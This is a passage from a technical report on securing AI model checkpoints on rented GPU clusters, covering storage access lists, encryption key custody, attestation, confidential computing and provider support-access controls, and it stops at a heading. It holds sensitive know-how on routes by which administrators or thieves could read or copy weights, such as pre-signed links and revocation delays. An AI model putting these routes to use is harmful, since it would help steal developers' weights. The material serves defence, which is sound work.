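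Containers make it harder to list who can read a checkpoint. A container runs a program with a restricted view of its machine, and many clusters use software called Kubernetes to manage containers. In one arrangement that the Lustre Collective describes, every node connects to a file system that all tenants share, and each container can access only its own tenant's directory. The Collective notes that this separation depends entirely on the security of Kubernetes and the containers. Lustre adds little protection because it currently assigns each client machine to a single tenant, even if several tenants have containers there. Anyone with root access to the node, outside the containers, could therefore read more than one tenant's files.

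An administrator of Kubernetes or of a scheduler such as Slurm may have no permission to read the checkpoint folder, but can start a job that reads it, because they control which programs run, on which machines and under which accounts. A full Kubernetes administrator can normally also read the passwords and keys that the cluster stores for its programs. Narrower roles help, for instance by letting only a few people start jobs in the training project. The list should also include automated accounts with the same rights, such as those used by the software that installs updates or by an AI agent that helps run the cluster.

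Storage administrators can read every file the system holds in readable form. They control the servers, the permissions and any client mapping, so file permissions can't keep them out. A provider can limit how many people have these rights and record what they do. To prevent administrators from reading the checkpoints, the developer has to encrypt them before they reach the storage, with a key the administrators can't obtain.

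Remote support from the storage vendor deserves two entries, one for monitoring data and one for administrator sessions. Monitoring data usually leaves out file contents, but an engineer with an administrator's session can read whatever the provider's own storage administrators can. Monitoring data isn't always enough to fix a problem. On Lablup's cluster, fixing the slow start included changing how the storage system deleted files and read ahead, which required administrative access. The setting that limits the vendor's access is usually outside the file system, in whatever controls when the vendor can connect and who approves it.

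Backup software has to read every file it copies, so administrators often exempt it from the restrictions on ordinary clients. That gives the backup operator access to the checkpoints and to the copies, which may be on a system with different permissions. A developer that already copies checkpoints to an object store can leave the checkpoint folder out of the general backup. Snapshots also need checking, because the Lustre manual recommends making them available on machines that users can reach, such as login nodes, so that people can restore their own files. A snapshot keeps the permissions that were in place when it was taken, so restricting a folder now doesn't restrict the copies of it in older snapshots.

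People who handle the disks bypass the file system. A single disk usually contains only parts of files, because large storage systems spread data over many drives, but a whole cabinet may contain complete checkpoints. Encrypting the drives protects the checkpoints as long as the keys aren't in the same cabinet. The people who handle the disks may not work for the provider. Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers* describes neoclouds taking space in colocation data centres, where a landlord houses several companies' equipment. The landlord's technicians and guards may be able to reach the disks.

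### Access to an object store

With an object store, the client signs each request with a secret key, and the service checks which account the key belongs to and what that account may do. This is much stronger than basic NFS, which trusts the user ID the client sends, so root on another machine can claim to be the training account. The weak points of object stores are overly broad permissions and stray copies of the keys.

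On Amazon's S3, whose interface many other object stores copy, files are private by default to the customer that owns their bucket, the named container that holds them. The customer grants access through policies attached to the bucket or to a user or program. Within one customer's account, either kind of policy is usually enough to grant access unless another rule forbids it. Someone who checks only the bucket's policy will therefore miss anyone whose own policy lets them read all buckets, which is common for administrators and data teams. A safer approach is a rule on the checkpoint bucket that refuses everyone outside a short list, though administrators who can edit that rule still count as having access.

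Many programs use long-lived keys, which work until someone disables them. Engineers paste these keys into scripts, configuration files and notebooks, and each copy gives its holder the same access from anywhere the service accepts connections. The access list should therefore record where each key is stored as well as which account it belongs to. Credentials that expire after a few hours largely solve this problem. A rule that accepts requests only from the developer's own networks limits where any remaining long-lived keys can be used.

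A pre-signed link is a web address that includes a signature. Anyone who has the link can download one file without an account until the link expires. On S3, a link can last up to seven days, though it fails sooner if the credentials used to sign it expire or lose their permissions. Stealing a full checkpoint this way could take thousands of links, one for each shard, but a weights-only copy may take far fewer, possibly just one.

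The service can't list existing links, because anyone with a suitable key can create one on their own computer without contacting it. The developer's list of who can read the checkpoint should therefore include everyone who can sign links for the bucket. S3 lets the bucket's owner reject signatures older than a set age, so the developer could, for example, make every link stop working ten minutes after it is signed.

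Programs that copy checkpoints from the parallel file system to the object store use service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. Such an account has to read the file system and write to the object store. Developers often give it full rights on both, so anyone who controls the copying program can read every checkpoint in either place, including old ones no longer on the file system. In many cases the account doesn't need to read the object store. Some tools do need read access to verify a copy, but the developer can still use a separate account for restoring old checkpoints and keep that account disabled until someone needs it.

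### Storage from a subcontractor

A provider may not run its own object store, although the list so far has assumed that it does. Blocks and Files' *Backblaze brings backend B2 Neo cloud storage to GPU server farms* describes B2 Neo, a white-label service that the storage company Backblaze sells to neoclouds. The neocloud offers Backblaze's storage under its own brand, at its own prices, and with its own name in the web address. Backblaze mentions model checkpoints among the data that customers need to keep there.

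The arrangement is attractive to a new provider. Gleb Budman, Backblaze's chief executive, claims that building even a basic object store takes 18 to 24 months, while a neocloud can launch B2 Neo in weeks. He is promoting a product, but a company struggling to install GPUs fast enough would probably rather buy an object store than build one. Other neoclouds may well make similar deals.

Neither the brand nor the web address shows who stores the data, so a copy that seems to involve one outside company may involve three or four. A developer might list the neocloud's storage administrators but overlook Backblaze's, who run the underlying system. The list should also include Backblaze's support engineers, the people who replace its disks, and the landlord of any building it rents.

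The neocloud also belongs on the list. It manages B2 Neo through an interface that sets up customers' storage and controls what users can do. A program or employee with full rights to that interface may well be able to create new credentials for a customer's files. The developer should find out which company can do this and whether the developer would be notified when someone does. B2 Neo downloads are also free, so an unexpected bill won't alert anyone to a large theft.

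The same question applies to the other rows. Enrico Signoretti of the storage company Cubbit told Computer Weekly that many neoclouds use technology that is largely based or operated overseas. Cubbit sells an alternative, so he has an interest in saying this. Even so, a customer can easily ask for each administrator's employer and country, which are hard to infer from a price list.

### A worked access list for one folder

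Suppose a folder on a Lustre file system holds a developer's newest checkpoints. The training account owns the folder, and an evaluation group can read it. The developer's engineers have root on the GPU nodes, and the provider's staff run the scheduler, the storage and the backups. Nobody has encrypted the checkpoints or the drives. In the dedicated case, the file system serves only this developer. In the shared case, the file system resembles the Lustre Collective's example, with a virtual network, translated user IDs and a directory for each tenant, but no shared keys.

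| Who (assumed set-up) | Dedicated storage | Shared storage | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training account | Whole folder | Whole folder | Fewer people who can run or edit the job |
| Evaluation group | Whole folder | Whole folder | Access only to a folder of weights-only files |
| Root on the developer's GPU nodes | Whole folder | Whole folder | Connecting the folder only to training nodes |
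| Root on another tenant's nodes | Nothing, as no other tenant connects | Nothing, if the network and client mapping work | Shared keys, or a separate file system |
| Scheduler administrators | Whole folder, by starting a job | Whole folder, by starting a job | Narrower roles for starting jobs |
| Storage administrators | Whole folder | Whole folder, and other tenants' files | Encryption before the data reaches storage |
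| Vendor's support engineers | Whole folder during an administrator's session | The same, including sessions for other tenants' faults | Monitoring data without an administrator's session |
| Backup operator | Whole folder, and any backup copies | The same, possibly in a backup shared by all tenants | Leaving the folder out of the general backup |
| Staff who handle disks | Parts of files, or more from a whole cabinet | The same, mixed with other tenants' data | Drive encryption with keys kept elsewhere |

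The two columns differ less than a buyer might expect, since most of the people who can read the folder work for the developer or the provider. One of the larger differences is not obvious from the vendor support row. On a dedicated system, a support engineer connects because this developer has a problem, so the developer will probably hear about it. On a shared system, an engineer who can read this folder may connect to fix a fault that affects only another tenant, and nobody has an obvious reason to tell the developer.

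## Encrypting checkpoints and choosing who holds the keys

Encryption can stop a storage administrator or backup operator from reading a checkpoint only if they can't use the key. Providers commonly encrypt stored data by default, so a developer who knows only that a checkpoint is encrypted knows little about who can read it. The developer also needs to know which machine encrypts the checkpoint, who controls that machine, and who can deny it the key.

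### One save and one restore

Most large systems encrypt a file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a wrapping key. The wrapping key stays in a key service, which uses it on behalf of authorized programs. Many key services run on hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices designed so that keys never leave them.

Suppose a training server is about to save one shard:

1. The server generates a random data key, usually 256 bits (32 bytes) long.
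2. It encrypts the shard with the data key.
3. It sends the data key to the key service over an encrypted connection. The service checks the server's permission, encrypts the data key with the wrapping key and returns the result, called a wrapped data key.
4. The server stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted shard and erases the plain data key from its memory.

To restore the shard later:

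1. The server reads the encrypted shard and the wrapped data key from storage.
2. It sends the wrapped data key to the key service.
3. The service checks the server's permission, logs the request, decrypts the data key and returns it.
4. The server decrypts the shard, loads it into GPU memory and erases the data key.

The key service only handles the 32-byte data key, however large the shard is. *Customer-Managed Keys for AWS KMS on Crusoe Cloud* (Kannan, Jensen and Liang, 2026) describes the same pattern at Crusoe, a neocloud. The pattern also makes wrapping keys easy to replace, because the developer re-encrypts only the small data keys and not 12 TB of checkpoint. However, replacing the wrapping key doesn't help against someone who already has a data key.

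Products differ in how much each data key covers. IBM Storage Scale creates one for every file (Gerrard, Bolinches and colleagues, 2024, *IBM Storage Scale*). VAST Data can give each tenant, or a chosen directory, its own. Alibaba Cloud's *Data encryption* describes a parallel file system with one data key for each file system. A leaked data key would expose one shard in IBM's design and every checkpoint on the file system in Alibaba's. But keys that cover less data require more requests to the key service. Assuming 1,000 servers each write eight shards, a save with one key per shard sends 8,000 requests. One data key per checkpoint is a sensible compromise if the service can't handle that many.

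In this example, the training server encrypted the checkpoint. In many storage products, the storage system follows the same steps instead, after the data arrives. Whichever machine does the encryption has both the plain data key and the plaintext (the unencrypted data) during the process.

### Five arrangements compared

The table compares five common arrangements. All of them leave the training job able to read its own checkpoints, as it must.

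| Arrangement | Who else can still read plaintext | If the key service fails | Reader it removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-encrypting disks | Anyone who reads through the storage system, including its administrators | Running disks keep working, but disks that restart may stay locked | Someone who takes a disk away |
| Provider-managed keys | Anyone with access to the files, and the storage administrators | Storage may not restart or open files, and the customer can only wait | Someone who takes disks away, if the keys are elsewhere |
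| Customer-managed keys in the provider's key service | Accounts with permission for both file and key, and the storage administrators | Reads and writes fail once the storage system's copies of the keys expire | Accounts with permission for the file but not the key |
| Customer-held keys outside the provider | The storage administrators, while the system has a usable key | The same, and the provider can't repair the customer's key service | The provider, once the customer refuses the key and old copies expire |
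| Client-side encryption | Root on the client machines, and anyone else who can get the key there | New jobs can't restore, but a running job can use any data key it still has | Storage administrators, the vendor's engineers and backup operators |

A self-encrypting disk has a chip that encrypts all data as it is written. Once the storage system has unlocked the disk at start-up, every read returns plaintext, so the encryption doesn't protect against someone who can read the disk through the running system. It is still worth having because disks fail and have to be taken away, and the data on them stays encrypted.

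Provider-managed keys are the usual default. CoreWeave's *Distributed File Storage* describes a shared file system on which VAST's software generates and manages the keys for the whole cluster, and neither users nor operators can access them. An administrator who can change file permissions can still read the files without the key, because the system decrypts them for anyone with permission to read them. CoreWeave also rents out single-tenant VAST clusters, each with its own keys, but VAST sets up and manages those keys, and customers have no direct control over them.

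With customer-managed keys, the customer creates a wrapping key in the provider's key service and decides who may use it. AWS's *Encrypting data at rest* describes this option for Amazon File Cache, a fast storage layer in front of slower storage. The main benefit is that reading a checkpoint requires a second permission, so an employee whose account can read every bucket still can't read the checkpoint if the key's policy excludes that account. The provider runs both the storage and the key service, so the customer relies on the provider to enforce the policy.

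A customer-held key removes reliance on the provider's key service. With AWS's *External key stores*, for example, a key manager that the customer runs outside AWS encrypts and decrypts data keys. AWS must send the manager a request each time, and the customer can log and refuse these requests.

Client-side encryption can be part of the file system or of the training software. IBM Storage Scale, Lustre and the open-source parallel file system CephFS all offer it. In Ceph's version, the storage servers receive encrypted file names and contents and never get the master keys. Client-side encryption is the only arrangement in the table that keeps plaintext away from the storage system altogether. It protects much less against people who control the GPU servers. If the provider's staff have root access there, the team that runs those servers can still read the checkpoints, even though the storage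 team no longer can.

Encryption also doesn't hide everything from the storage team. File sizes and save times stay visible, and VAST could estimate model sizes from such information. Names may be visible too. CoreWeave's object store doesn't encrypt object names, bucket names or tags by default, and the company advises customers to keep confidential information out of them. A developer should choose names that don't reveal which checkpoint is final.

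### What a customer-held key can and can't prevent

When the storage system handles decryption, a customer who holds the key can refuse future use of the data, but plaintext still appears in the provider's systems while the key is in use.

According to VAST, its storage system receives data in readable form and encrypts it in 512-byte pieces before confirming the write. Later, without any request from the customer, the system decrypts the data, looks for similarities that would let it store less, encrypts the smaller version and moves it to cheaper flash. It decrypts the data again whenever a client reads it. A customer can keep the keys in an outside key manager, but the storage servers fetch them and hold them in memory to encrypt and decrypt the data.

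VAST Data's system never writes those keys to disk or returns them through any command or interface, and it disables the debugging tools that could inspect its memory. These measures should make the keys hard to extract. But a storage administrator who gives themselves access to the checkpoint folder can copy the files, and the system will decrypt them as it normally does. Revoking the key afterwards has no effect on that plaintext copy.

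Some object stores let the customer send a key with every request instead of connecting a key service. CoreWeave's *About SSE-C* says that the customer sends a 256-bit key along with the file. CoreWeave encrypts the file and keeps a hash of the key rather than the key itself. The hash is a short fingerprint for checking that the customer supplies the same key next time. Nobody can recover a properly random key from its hash. A key made from a password would be less safe, because someone with the hash could test guesses against it.

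The provider's software still has the key during each request. Google Cloud's *Customer-supplied encryption keys* states that, in its equivalent feature, the raw key stays in the storage system's memory until the operation finishes. The customer hands over the key itself with each request, whereas a key service would require only permission to use it.

CoreWeave's object store comes with LOTA, software on each server that caches files near the GPUs. When a customer sends its own key through LOTA, the software encrypts and decrypts data on the client machine, and CoreWeave says that even root on that machine can't read the cached data without the key. That seems right for files at rest in the cache, but root could presumably still look for the key in memory during a request. Traffic between the customer's containers and LOTA is also unencrypted by default and relies on network separation for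 protection. This setup is close to client-side encryption, except that the provider writes and operates the encryption software.

### Cached keys and revocation

Storage systems keep keys in memory because calling the key service before every read would be slow. A revoked key therefore keeps working until the system next contacts the key service, or until it receives notice of the revocation and erases its copy.

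Relativity, which makes software for legal work, warns customers that revocation can take up to an hour because one of its services caches the data key for that long. NVIDIA's *Customer Cache Data Protection* gives the same figure for a service on Microsoft's Azure, which can take that long to pass on a change in the key's status. Kannan and colleagues describe revocation at Crusoe as immediate. The customer removes Crusoe's permission in its own AWS account, and Crusoe can no longer decrypt the data. They don't discuss how long Crusoe keeps an already unwrapped data key in memory, so a customer should ask.

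At an assumed 10 GB per second, a thief could copy 36 TB in an hour, enough for three full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. Even a five-minute limit would allow 3 TB, more than the 2 TB weights-only file. Revocation will therefore rarely stop a fast copy in progress, but it is a good way to end a provider's access after a contract or to contain a breach that may continue.

Revoking a key also doesn't remove plaintext outside the storage system. A job that has already loaded the checkpoint keeps it in GPU memory, and parts may remain in the page cache of each server that read it. IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device* warns of a similar problem with client-side encryption, where readable data from encrypted files can end up on a cache disk inside the client machine if an administrator allows it. After revoking a key, a developer needs to stop the jobs that used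 it and clear those caches.

Caching keys for a shorter time makes revocation faster but makes training more dependent on the key service. If the service is down for 20 minutes, a run that caches keys for an hour may be unaffected, but one that caches them for five minutes will probably fail to save checkpoints. The GPUs can keep training without saving, but a crash during the outage then loses more progress, and the run can't restart until the key service is back. A developer that runs its own key service should therefore have at least two copies of it, in different buildings.

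### CoreWeave's Remote Key Encryption

CoreWeave announced Remote Key Encryption on 21 October 2026, as part of a security programme that also includes controls on its support staff's access. Customers keep their keys in a system they already operate, which can be a software key manager, a hardware security module or another cloud's key service. CoreWeave describes the encrypted data it stores as "ciphertext we cannot read without deriving a key from your source."

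The customer sets a time limit on each derived key. When the limit passes, CoreWeave's system has to derive the key again, which fails if the customer has revoked access. Revocation therefore takes effect only at the next derivation. The time limit is the setting to look at first, since it determines both how long revocation can take and how long an outage the storage can survive.

CoreWeave says the customer's key never reaches it, which is probably accurate for the wrapping key. But the wording about deriving a key implies that CoreWeave's systems obtain some working key, and anything that holds that key can decrypt the data until the time limit passes. CoreWeave also says it can never access a customer's data without a specific grant. A customer makes such a grant by letting the service read checkpoints for a training run, and the grant lasts as long as the run is using the storage.

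CoreWeave doesn't specify in its announcement where decryption happens, which determines whether storage administrators can still read the checkpoints. It also refers only to "data at rest", without naming the storage products that will support the feature. Support for file systems matters most for checkpoints, since they are usually saved there first.

### Features on sale and features planned

CoreWeave's object store has supported customer-provided keys since August 2025, according to CoreWeave (2025). CoreWeave also announced Remote Key Encryption, which it planned to release in limited availability in the last quarter of 2026. Crusoe was selling a comparable feature by September 2026.

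| Product | What does the decrypting | Where the customer's key or wrapping key is | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave object store, customer-provided keys | CoreWeave's software | With the customer, who sends it with each request | On sale |
| CoreWeave Remote Key Encryption | Not specified | The customer's own key system | Limited availability planned for late 2026 |
| CoreWeave file storage, shared or dedicated | VAST's storage system | VAST's software | On sale |
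| Crusoe customer-managed keys | Crusoe's systems | The customer's AWS account | On sale |
| AWS external key stores | AWS services | A key manager the customer runs outside AWS | On sale |
| Alibaba Cloud parallel file system | Alibaba's storage system | Alibaba's key service | On sale |
| VAST with an outside key manager | VAST's storage system | The outside key manager | Offered by the vendor |
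| IBM Storage Scale, file-system encryption | Client machines | A separate key manager | Offered by the vendor |
| Lustre client encryption | Client machines | With whoever sets up the clients | Part of Lustre 2.15 |

The two VAST rows show why relying on a storage vendor's feature list is risky, since the cloud provider may not offer every feature on it. VAST supports six outside key managers, including products from Thales and HashiCorp, and can dedicate one to a single tenant. But CoreWeave's documents for its VAST-based services describe only keys that VAST manages. A developer that rents a dedicated cluster could reasonably ask CoreWeave to connect an outside key manager, since VAST's software already supports it.

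In Crusoe's set-up, the customer creates a role in its AWS account that lets Crusoe use one particular key, and the role works only for that customer's Crusoe project. Crusoe tests the connection by encrypting and decrypting a small value before activating it. Every later use of the key appears in the customer's AWS logs under the project's name. The logs show when data keys are unwrapped but not when files are read, so if one data key covers a large volume, a single log entry could represent many reads.

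IBM Storage Scale can wrap a file's key with more than one master key, and a reader then needs all of them. If two teams each controlled one key, neither could open a checkpoint alone.

### The cost of encrypting on the client

Developers sometimes worry that client-side encryption will slow training. The arithmetic suggests that it needn't. Assume that 1,000 servers save a 12 TB checkpoint in 60 seconds:

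12,000 GB ÷ 60 s = 200 GB/s

200 GB/s ÷ 1,000 servers = 0.2 GB/s per server.

AES-GCM is a widely used method that encrypts data and detects changes to it. At an assumed 2 GB/s per processor core, a cautious figure for recent server processors with built-in AES instructions, each server would need a tenth of a core if the run spreads its saves evenly across all the servers. If only 100 of the servers write, each has to encrypt 2 GB/s and needs one full core of the dozens it has.

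Each machine in a smaller cluster may have to encrypt and decrypt more data per second. Lablup's figures for its 60 training servers work out to roughly 1.2 GB/s per server during a save and 2.5 GB/s during a restart. At the same assumed speed per core, each server would need less than one core to encrypt during a save and between one and two to decrypt during a restart.

*Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2022) reports a more realistic test, which covered a whole file system and used a single 20-core client connected to flash storage. Encryption slowed large writes by 5–10%, small writes by 15%, and reads by less than 10%. Early versions slowed writes by 30–35%, so the quality of the software matters at least as much as the cipher. The test used AES-XTS, which needs slightly less computation than AES-GCM because it doesn't detect changes to the data. A developer that plans to use AES-GCM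 should measure the slowdown on its own servers.

A 10% slowdown in saving has very little effect on a run. With Lablup's failure rate and 18-second saves, and assuming that training stops during each save, the Young–Daly formula gives an estimated loss of about 1.3% of the run to saving and failures. If encryption lengthens each save to 19.8 seconds, the loss rises to 1.4%. Many systems copy the state to host memory and encrypt it in the background, which should make the effect even smaller.

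Client-side encryption can also remove the need for separate encryption in transit. CoreWeave's shared file system doesn't support encryption between the customer's containers and the storage, so checkpoint shards cross that network in readable form unless the client has already encrypted them.

### Integrity, lost keys and lost compression

Someone who can't read a checkpoint may still be able to alter it. With AES-XTS, which VAST's system uses and Buisson tested, an altered block decrypts to scrambled data without triggering an error. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, fscrypt doesn't guarantee confidentiality or authenticity if an attacker can manipulate the stored files before an authorised user opens them. Lustre's client encryption is built on fscrypt, so the warning is relevant there too. Tampering can do more than ruin a training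 run, because some checkpoint formats can run code when a program loads them.

AES-GCM adds a short tag to the encrypted data, and decryption fails if anyone has changed even one bit. Software must use a different number, called a nonce, for each encryption under the same key. Using a fresh data key for each shard removes most of the risk of a repeated nonce. One encryption can cover at most about 64 GB, so larger shards need splitting.

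If an authentication tag covers only a shard's contents, someone can replace the shard with an older, genuine one and the check will still pass. To catch this, the saving software can include the training step and the shard's name in the data the tag covers. It can also sign a list of all the checkpoint's shards, so that the restore software can detect a missing one. The restore software should check the signature and every tag before any program loads the files.

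Losing the wrapping key makes every checkpoint that depends on it unreadable. CoreWeave warns users of customer-provided keys that neither they nor CoreWeave can then recover the data. A run in progress would survive, because its state is still in GPU memory and the software can save it again under a new key, but the older checkpoints would be lost. A developer can also delete data deliberately by destroying its keys. To guard against accidental loss, a developer should keep a backup of the wrapping key somewhere separate, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. The developer should require more than one person to use the backup, and practise restoring a checkpoint with it.

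Client-side encryption also stops the storage system from saving space, because encrypted data looks random and doesn't compress, and identical files encrypted with different keys no longer match. Assuming the storage system could normally shrink checkpoints by 20%, the 1,140 TB on the parallel file system in the assumed run would take up only 912 TB without client-side encryption. Compressing each shard before encrypting it recovers some of the savings. On VAST, an administrator can also let several tenants share one set of keys so that the system can save space across all of their data, but a developer with secret weights should refuse this.

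Backup tools may also stop working. Buisson explained in 2022 that Lustre clients without the key couldn't read even the encrypted contents of files, so backup and archiving programs either failed or needed the key. With the key, they could write plaintext copies elsewhere. He proposed a way for such tools to copy the encrypted data directly. Encryption inside the training software avoids the problem, because the file system stores the encrypted checkpoints as ordinary files, which any tool can copy without the key.

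### Releasing keys only to approved machines

A key service normally identifies a program by its credentials, so anyone who copies them may be able to get the key from another machine. Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which machine is running and which software it started with. It lets the service check the machine as well as the credentials.

OPAQUE, a company that sells protected environments for AI, published an open standard for this in September 2026, called Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for model developers whose customers run the weights on their own machines, but a checkpoint restore could work in the same way. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the exchange:

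1. The program asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the rules require it, sign evidence that combines the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything matches the approved conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

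The evidence that this works in practice is still limited. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two clouds. The public test suite has 91 checks, but they use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's signatures, so passing them shows only that the program's logic is right. A valid signature also can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

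If the developer measures only the operating system and not the training script, anyone who can edit the script, including the scheduler administrators in the earlier access list, can still have an approved machine decrypt the checkpoint and copy it elsewhere. But researchers change training code often, and approving each version takes effort. A workable compromise may be to measure a small, rarely changed program that handles the keys and the checkpoint files, and to keep the frequently edited code away from both.

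CoreWeave included attestation services in its October announcement and says a customer's key system can require valid evidence before releasing a secret. If the customer holds the key, this check would keep the key from reaching an unapproved machine. But if the approved machine is an ordinary server, someone with root access could still read its memory after the key arrives.

### Confidential computing during a save

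NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* points out that encryption in storage and on the network doesn't protect data while a program is using it, because the program needs the plaintext in memory. Confidential computing protects data in use with a hardware-protected area called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies it from outside gets only ciphertext. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the hardware also provides the signed evidence for attestation and destroys the keys when the enclave shuts down. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can extend this protection to the weights in GPU memory.

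When a checkpoint is saved in a confidential set-up, the GPU encrypts the data on its way to host memory and the receiving buffer is inside the enclave, so root on the host can't read the data in transit or in the buffer. This protection ends when the software writes the file. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists storage and network security outside the enclave among the things its design doesn't cover. If the software doesn't encrypt the checkpoint before writing it, the provider could therefore read the weights from storage, even if it couldn't read them during training.

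The remedy is to encrypt each shard with a data key inside the enclave before writing it. The developer holds the key that wraps this data key and releases the wrapping key only after attestation. Restores must also decrypt the shards inside an approved enclave. Systems like TierCheck keep extra copies in the memory of neighbouring servers. The software must encrypt those copies in transit, and the receiving memory must be in an enclave.

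With these measures in place, neither the storage administrators nor root on the host can read the checkpoint through ordinary access. Only the training job, the people who can change the approved software, and anyone who can defeat the hardware protections can still read it. Physical attacks remain a gap for a developer worried about attacks by states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that commercial designs leave physical attacks out of scope and that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on the processor's enclave for isolation.

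CoreWeave did not yet offer the full combination in October 2026. It said it intended to support NVIDIA's third generation of confidential computing, on servers due in the last quarter of the year. It planned to start with selected bare-metal machines, which a customer rents whole, and extend the protection to other set-ups later. On servers without it, client-side encryption stops storage staff from reading the checkpoint, but anyone with root on the GPU servers can still read it before the software encrypts it.

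## Limiting the provider's access and the routes out

On a rented cluster, some people with root on the GPU servers may work for the provider. A developer that can't shut them out completely can still decide when they connect and check what they did. It can also limit how fast data leaves the cluster, so that a thief who reaches a checkpoint has trouble copying it out.

### Approving each support session

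An administrator with standing access can log in at any time, whether or not anything is broken. If administrators instead need approval for each session, a stolen password is much less useful, because the thief also needs somebody to approve the request.

According to CoreWeave's *Support access management*, the company's staff have no standing access to customers' environments and must request it for a limited time. A customer can ask CoreWeave to switch on a feature, called Support Access Management, that lets the customer approve or refuse each request:

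1. A CoreWeave engineer asks for access to a cluster or server, stating the reason and the permissions needed.
2. The customer receives a notice, for example in a shared Slack channel.
3. Anyone at the customer with the approver role can accept or refuse. If nobody answers within two hours, the request expires.
4. After eight hours, by default, CoreWeave's system ends the session.

The permissions in the request are worth checking carefully. On a Kubernetes cluster, the engineer can ask for a read-only role that can't see stored passwords and keys, or for full control. On a physical server, CoreWeave typically asks to log in as a user who can run commands as root, which lets the engineer read any unencrypted checkpoint the server can reach. A faulty server has often left the training run already, so the developer can disconnect it from the checkpoint storage before approving the session.

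CoreWeave lists only Kubernetes clusters and the servers beneath them as covered. A customer may not get to approve a storage administrator's session, so it should ask CoreWeave who does.

The eight-hour default is also longer than many repairs. CoreWeave said in its October 2026 announcement that access ends when the authorized activity does. But under the documented default, access could continue for more than seven hours after a 20-minute repair unless someone closes the session.

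Waiting for approval costs money, and CoreWeave doesn't count the wait as downtime under its service guarantees. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a 10,000-GPU run that sits idle for two hours loses $40,000. Approvers will feel pressure to accept everything quickly, especially at night. CoreWeave recommends having approvers in several time zones, which should help.

If the approval system fails and CoreWeave needs immediate access, it asks for written approval by Slack or email. Someone who had taken over an employee's email account might be able to give that approval. The developer should agree with CoreWeave beforehand on who may approve access and on a second way to confirm the approval, such as a phone call.

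Other companies offer similar features, such as Red Hat's *Approved access*. If a customer refuses an access request, it has to give a reason, and Red Hat's engineers can't work directly on the affected systems.

### Two-person approval, separate administrators and outside logs

CoreWeave accepts approval from one person at the customer, but the developer can make its own rule that two people must approve any session that could expose a checkpoint. Suppose 20 administrators can each read the checkpoints alone, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account. The chance that at least one does in a given year is about 2%. If reading the checkpoints takes two of the 20, and their failures are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Real failures are not fully independent, since one intruder may take over several accounts and a busy colleague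 may approve a request without reading it. This makes the benefit smaller, but it is probably still large.

The people who run the storage should not also control the keys. An administrator who can both open the checkpoint folder and grant permission to use the key can decrypt the checkpoints without anyone else's help. Separating the two jobs works best with client-side encryption, because otherwise the storage system decrypts files for its own administrators. The developer should also check who can reset passwords, because anyone who can reset both teams' passwords can act as either team.

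Logs are of little use if the people they describe can edit them, so the developer should receive a copy of each entry as it happens, on a system the provider can't reach, and keep the copies in storage that nobody can alter for a fixed period. CoreWeave can forward two kinds of log in real time: access requests and the decisions on them, and actions on the Kubernetes cluster. It doesn't promise to keep either for the customer, so a developer that sets up forwarding only after an incident may find no logs of it.

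The most useful log, the list of commands an engineer ran during a session, arrives more slowly. CoreWeave keeps it for 12 months and provides it on request within 24 hours, which is good enough for an investigation but too slow to stop a theft.

A log can also be built so that missing entries show. The software adds to each entry a hash calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1).

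If someone changes or removes a log entry, the hashes after it no longer match. Checking the hashes can't detect an event that the provider's system never recorded, so the developer also needs a record from another source, such as the logs of a key service that the developer runs.

### AWS Nitro and the NCC Group review

AWS says it has removed the ability to log in to its own servers altogether. Its Nitro System combines AWS-designed cards that handle networking and storage, a security chip that checks a server's software at start-up, and a minimal hypervisor, the program that divides a server among tenants. AWS has used the Nitro System for the rented servers launched since early 2018.

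AWS says it designed Nitro servers so that no person or system can log in to them, read the memory of a customer's machine, or read customer data on encrypted local disks or encrypted EBS volumes, which are virtual disks that a server reaches over the network. Operators doing maintenance can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS accepts that its engineers therefore can't investigate some rare faults on the live machine and have to reproduce them with the customer on separate test hardware.

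In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review seven claims about its Nitro System. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of NCC's report, concluded that the design fully supported all seven. Redford and Kuan examined the maintenance commands, the staff who may use them, and how AWS develops and releases Nitro software. They also described limits that other providers could copy, such as operator permissions that expire quickly and quotas on how many systems one operator can affect in a given period.

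The review covered less than its conclusion may suggest. Redford and Kuan interviewed Nitro engineers and read AWS's internal documents, but did no hands-on testing and couldn't confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. They did not assess the Nitro cards, the hypervisor, the firmware or the physical security of the data centres. The report is good evidence that AWS designed its maintenance commands carefully, but much weaker evidence of how well the machines would withstand a skilled attack.

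The assurance about Nitro also covers little of the storage that checkpoints normally use. The claim about stored data applies to local disks and encrypted EBS volumes, but customers can still choose unencrypted EBS volumes. It doesn't mention S3 or Amazon's managed Lustre service. Those services may well run on Nitro servers, but the team operating each one would then be in the position of a tenant. Nitro would keep AWS's server operators out of that team's machines, but wouldn't restrict what the team does with the data on them.

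AWS may have other controls for those services. It has published a separate claim of no operator access for its managed Kubernetes control plane, and says NCC Group reviewed it too. A developer should ask for an equally specific statement about each storage service that will hold its checkpoints.

### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

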